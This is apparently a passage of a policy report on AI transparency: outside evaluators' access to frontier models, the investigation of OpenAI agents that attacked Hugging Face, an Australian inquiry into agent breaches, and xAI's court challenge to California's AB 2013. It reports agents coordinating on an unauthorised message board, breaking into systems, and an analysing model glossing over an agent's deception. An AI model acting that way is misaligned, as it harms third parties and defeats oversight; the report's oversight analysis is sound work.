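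Deeper access makes it less likely that evaluators will miss a dangerous ability. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack when someone asks directly, but help after a little retraining. Time also matters, and evaluators may get no access before release, a few days, or more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

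Deeper access can also reveal more. Evaluators can use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and design. Evaluators who test the safety filters learn how to get past them. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a real attack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably control these risks. Evaluators could examine parts of the model online without being able to copy its weights. Their accounts could expire automatically, and the developer could log every file they opened. They could read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions are routine in other industries, which is encouraging but doesn't show how well they work for frontier models. Some newer tools would let evaluators run tests without seeing the underlying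 secrets, but they are still too slow for very large models.

The levels could make complaints more precise. The EU's code of practice says developers must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. An evaluator could object that a developer had offered only AL1 access to a model whose capabilities called for a higher level. But the levels don't give anyone a right to access, and most go beyond what a requester needs to contest a redaction. Usually she only needs someone she trusts to read the hidden passage. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a regulator can impose a secure reading arrangement when a company raises a security objection.

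### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave three outsiders more access than most researchers get. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The three also published the terms on which they worked.

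OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators used about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and said in their drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. In total, they spent six days on its premises. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

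The Decoder, a technology news site, lists what METR says a thorough investigation of this kind would need. The table compares that list with what the investigators had.

| What METR says investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
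| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it also meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do it again.

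The agreed scope left out other important subjects. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators answered seven agreed questions, none of which covered whether the attack was part of a pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate.

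The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators attribute these restrictions to intellectual property, not to danger. Large amounts of raw reasoning might help a competitor imitate a model, but it's hard to see how a few dozen more short quotations would.

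The public report does have one feature other developers could copy. It opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Readers therefore have the opinion of someone who saw the full version, which no reader of a redacted safety report in California gets.

The value of that opinion depends on the investigators' independence. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with developers. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who needs to be invited back faces the same pressure, even if the developer never mentions it.

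The investigation also bears on Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. The three investigators had too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analysing. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. A summary like that would be a poor substitute for letting an expert see the original.

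OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders and for providing more data when they asked. The investigators had some bargaining power because they could write that the evidence was incomplete, which would have made the report less useful to OpenAI. But if OpenAI had refused the extra data or insisted on removing an important finding, they would have had no one to appeal to and could only have complained publicly or walked away. Hugging Face, a journalist or a rival team of researchers could not have demanded the same access either. A right to contest a refusal would have let someone other than OpenAI decide whether the date range was too narrow and whether the redactions were justified.

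### OpenAI before an Australian inquiry

In October 2026, Australian politicians questioned OpenAI about a different incident, without having to agree a list of topics with the company. OpenAI had learnt in August that its agent had reached the Medicare statistics on 18 June. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address.

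The head of an Australian Senate inquiry said it had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). The companies were not going to attend its hearing on 1 October (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses, but a summons is hard to enforce against someone in California.

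On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a separate joint committee in Sydney. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes the hearings as public, and Parliament filmed them. None of the press accounts mentions OpenAI giving evidence in private. The "full public glare" in Pearlman's headline refers to Altman's absence, not to a closed session.

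Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. That is a strong argument for compulsory reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome.

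The committee heard less evidence it could check. Kwon said OpenAI had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both statements may be true, but the committee's 12 politicians could hardly verify them by asking questions. They would have needed technical experts with access to the companies' logs.

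The METR and Redwood investigators had logs but could ask only the agreed questions and needed OpenAI's permission to publish what they found. The committee could ask almost anything in public but had to rely on the answers it was given. Parliament could combine these approaches by appointing its own experts to examine the logs in private and report to the committee. The companies could still object to publishing particular details, but they wouldn't choose the experts or the dates.

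## Can developers defeat disclosure laws in court?

A developer can ask a court to strike down a disclosure law instead of defending its refusal to disclose. If it wins, it no longer has to justify its redactions, and others covered by the law benefit too. In the United States, developers can invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, including the freedom to say nothing. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, relies on both in its lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training-data law. It lost the first round in March 2026, and its appeal was still pending in late November.

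### Property in secrets

A company that has to publish a trade secret loses it for good. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that the government may have to pay for this loss.

Monsanto had to give the EPA data on its pesticides' effects before it could sell them. It objected to rules that let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court's decision on each set of data depended on how the law protected such data when Monsanto submitted it.

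From 1972 to 1978, the law forbade the EPA to disclose data that a company had marked as a trade secret. The Court held that Monsanto had reasonably relied on this promise when it invested in research, so the government would have to pay for breaking it. In 1978, Congress opened the methods and results of pesticide safety tests to the public, while still protecting manufacturing processes. Companies that submitted data after that knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell, so the government did not owe them compensation.

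Monsanto also had no claim over data it submitted before 1972. The law hadn't yet promised secrecy, and the Court thought a company in an industry of such public concern should have foreseen that the government might decide to disclose the data. A state defending an AI law could make the same argument.

Massachusetts later required tobacco companies to tell the state what they added to each brand of cigarette, and allowed it to publish the lists if that might reduce risks to health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, struck down the disclosure requirement. The ruling went further than *Monsanto*, where the company could only claim compensation. It also protected the companies even though Massachusetts hadn't promised to keep the lists secret, because they could rely on the general protection that state law gives trade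 secrets.

According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), that remains the only case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a recipe destroys its owner's property, which is automatically a taking. The other applied the usual test, from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers how much value the owner loses, whether the owner reasonably relied on the old rules when investing, and the character of the government's action.

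The decision doesn't bind courts in California, and its remedy may be out of date. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts normally shouldn't block a government action as a taking if the owner can claim compensation afterwards. A developer that proved a taking today might therefore receive compensation while the disclosure law stayed in force.

### Why generous redaction rules could backfire

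Suppose a developer invents a safety test in 2027 and redacts it from its reports, as California's SB 53 allows for trade secrets. In 2030, the state narrows the exception and tells the developer to publish the test. The developer could argue that it had spent millions of dollars on the test because the law let it keep the details secret.

Hattingh (2026) warns in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that this kind of reliance makes transparency rules hard to change later. He sees a chance to set different expectations now, while the industry is young, which is another reason for his proposed public-interest limit on redactions.

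The developer wouldn't necessarily win. Permission to redact a report isn't a promise of permanent secrecy, and Monsanto got nothing for the years when the law didn't address secrecy. But the dispute would be expensive and its result uncertain. Legislators could make the state's position much stronger by stating in the statute that they may narrow the exception and that no one should invest on the assumption that they won't.

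### The right to say nothing

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. The Court reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells.

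Courts apply stricter tests to other kinds of speech.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information about a company's goods or services | The requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
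| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel non-commercial speech | The law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest |

The legal test a court applies often determines who wins. Suppose a state requires developers to publish how often a model gave useful help in a biological-weapons evaluation. Under *Zauderer*, the state could probably win by explaining why customers might reasonably want to know. Under *Central Hudson*, it might need evidence that the figure helps customers. Under strict scrutiny, the developer could argue that a confidential report to a regulator would protect the public just as well, and the state would have trouble explaining why the figure had to be public.

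Musk's social network X has already won a case against a disclosure law. California required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that the law probably made companies reveal their opinions on politically contested subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass, and ruled for X. This gives AI developers good reason to describe a disclosure law as a demand for their opinions.

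### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 applies to developers that offer generative AI to Californians, including for free. They must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train each system released or substantially modified since January 2022. The summary must cover at least 12 topics. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces the full list in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a long extract from the district court's ruling.

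The topics include who owns the datasets or where they came from, how they serve the system's purpose, and roughly how many data points they contain and of what types. Developers must also state whether the data includes copyrighted work or personal information and whether they bought or licensed it. They must describe how and why they cleaned the data, when they collected and first used it, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

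The law exempts systems used only for security, operating aircraft or national defence. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. But it doesn't require developers to publish datasets, model weights or safety-test results.

### Why the judge refused to block the law

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it in the meantime. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal found that it hadn't done so on any of its three claims.

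xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. A rival that knew them could see what its own training lacked. xAI says that publication would destroy this property outright, and that the law would fail the *Penn Central* test anyway because the company began investing in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024.

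Bernal accepted that information about training data could be a trade secret, but found xAI's account of its own data too abstract. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), xAI hadn't shown how its datasets differed from competitors' in ways that deserved protection. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". xAI can still try to prove its trade secret claim with more specific evidence, which it could ask to file confidentially.

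The wording of AB 2013 makes the law difficult to defeat in court. Hattingh points out that a developer with an ingenious way of filtering data can disclose that it filters the data without revealing how. xAI had itself posted a short summary that it said gave away no secrets, although it feared that California would demand more. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that xAI's claim will be much weaker if the attorney general accepts the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted.

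The vagueness that makes some AB 2013 summaries nearly useless to readers also helps the state defend the law. If legislators required more informative summaries, the law would be easier to challenge in court.

**Speech.** xAI wanted Judge Bernal to apply strict scrutiny, arguing that the law dictates what the company must talk about and is meant to influence Grok's answers by exposing its training data. Bernal found nothing in the statute intended to influence any model's answers. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

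Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. He thought it "strains credulity" that no customer could learn anything useful from a summary. But he found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since later evidence might show that the summaries help customers little or that the law requires more than necessary. He wrote that he might have been inclined to find that AB 2013 met the *Zauderer* standard, so his choice of test allowed xAI's speech claim to continue.

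A law can be unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or say how detailed a summary must be. Bernal thought the law's list of topics probably gave developers enough guidance, and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He left some questions for later, including whether "training" data means the same as data used in "development".

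### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its main complaint about the ruling. The company says California defended the law only by appealing to "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had recognised as insufficient, and that he then speculated that the state might find a better reason later. This is a fair criticism if the state really offered nothing else, because the state has to justify the law under *Central Hudson*.

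California replied that AB 2013 gives people facts they can use to choose a model, which it called "classic commercial speech" (brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The fullest reply to xAI's other arguments is a brief from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), and 28 scholars and civil-society groups. It supports California, so its account of earlier cases is partisan.

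xAI argues that the summaries aren't commercial speech because they don't propose a sale and it has no economic reason to publish them. The nonprofit answers that tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings either. xAI also compares AB 2013 to the law that X defeated. The nonprofit says that law made companies explain their policies on subjects the state had chosen, while AB 2013 asks for facts about a product. It wants the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*, as the court has done before in cases that didn't involve misleading advertisements.

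The two sides also disagree about *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. The law requires manufacturers to report to a state agency, which generally publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. xAI says reporting to the government differs from having to publish a statement oneself. As of July 2026, a request to pause the *Stolfi* ruling was still before the Supreme Court, so the precedent may not last.

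At the district court hearing, xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients to explain why it should stay secret. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that xAI therefore can't deny that a summary of that data resembles an ingredient label. The comparison helps both sides, because food companies have to list their ingredients but the tobacco companies in *Philip Morris* won the right to keep theirs secret.

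Some of California's other supporters make a more direct connection to safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy says on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing dangerous material from training data may be the best protection against a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. An AB 2013 summary might mention such filtering but wouldn't show whether it worked. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argued in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have considerable freedom to require accurate information about products.

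At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). If xAI loses the appeal, it can still return to Bernal's court and try to prove its claims.

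### Would the same arguments defeat a safety-disclosure law?

A ruling on AB 2013 won't settle whether a state can require developers to publish evaluation results or risk assessments. The table gives a rough prediction for laws with no exception for trade secrets.

| What the law makes the developer publish | Property argument | Speech argument |
|---|---|---|
| A general summary of training data | Weak unless the summary reveals a specific secret | Weak under *Zauderer*, uncertain under *Central Hudson* |
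| The score on a safety test | Weak, because a score rarely helps a rival build anything | Weak, because it is a measured fact about a product |
| Test questions and scoring code | Strong if they are valuable and still secret | Moderate, because the state must explain why the public needs so much detail |
| The reasons for judging a risk acceptable | Depends on the detail | Stronger, because the reasons include opinions |
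| A warning in the state's own words | Weak | Strong if experts disagree about the danger |

A safety law would probably be easier than AB 2013 to defend against a claim that it takes property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government cited *Monsanto* to defend a programme that took part of farmers' raisin crops. The Supreme Court answered that *Monsanto* was about safety information on hazardous substances and had little to do with raisins. A frontier model that might help someone make a weapon is more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* than like raisins. Musser suggests that states could also defend rules on sharing safety-test information by citing their traditional power to protect public health, though he isn't sure that courts would agree.

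The property argument is unlikely to defeat the current state laws on frontier models, because those laws let developers redact trade secrets. It would matter if a state removed that exception or gave requesters a right to secret documents.

The speech argument is harder to predict. A test score resembles the facts on a food label, but a developer gives its opinion when it has to explain why it considers a catastrophic risk acceptable. The developer could compare this requirement to the one in *X Corp.*, especially since the state chose and defined the risk. California could reply that the developer is explaining the safety of its own product in its own words. Those points distinguish SB 53 from the cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2023 because scientists disagreed about the danger.

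The climate ruling that the judges mentioned may help California here. It probably concerned two state laws. A lower court, the US District Court for the Central District of California, had also declined to block them in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. One of the laws requires large companies to report how climate change threatens their finances and what they are doing about it. Like an AI risk assessment, such a report combines facts with judgement.

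A developer might do better challenging disclosures about models it uses only internally. Courts allow states to require commercial information mainly because it helps people decide what to buy, and nobody can buy those models. Sokhansanj warns that if xAI persuaded the courts to limit *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements or offers of sale, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would also be at risk, along with many financial and environmental disclosure rules.

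### How to write a law that survives

Legislators can reduce the risk of a successful property claim by giving clear notice. A law that applies only to models released after a future date, and specifies what developers will have to publish, puts developers in Monsanto's position after 1978. AB 2013 is weaker because it reaches back to 2022, and a developer building a model that year couldn't have taken the law into account. But notice may not be enough. Musser reports that scholars disagree about whether a government can make companies give up property rights in return for permission to sell.

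A hearing before release would let the developer identify the exact passage it considers secret and explain how releasing it would cause harm. The reviewer could then decide whether the public needs that passage. xAI itself contrasts AB 2013 with laws that require such case-by-case decisions. The hearing would need a short deadline, since developers can benefit from delay.

Musser also recommends giving developers a way to claim compensation, such as the arbitration that pesticide companies had to use before they could sue. A court would then have less reason to strike down the whole law. But a state might have to pay millions of dollars for a single testing method, so it would need to choose carefully which secrets to publish. Paying for a secret also wouldn't answer a First Amendment claim.

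A disclosure law should require specific facts, such as the date of a test, the model version and the number of failures, because a developer would struggle to argue that these are political opinions. Legislators could still require a risk assessment, but in a separate clause, so that a court could strike down that requirement and leave the others in force.

If publication would destroy a secret's value, the law could require the developer to send the full document to a regulator for confidential review and make only the conclusion public. The secret would keep its value, so the developer would have little to claim as a taking. But this option gives developers an argument against publishing anything else, because under *Central Hudson* they can say a confidential report would have been enough. Legislators should therefore record why people outside government need each fact the law makes public.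 For example, a hospital choosing between two models can't compare their failure rates if only the regulator can see those rates.
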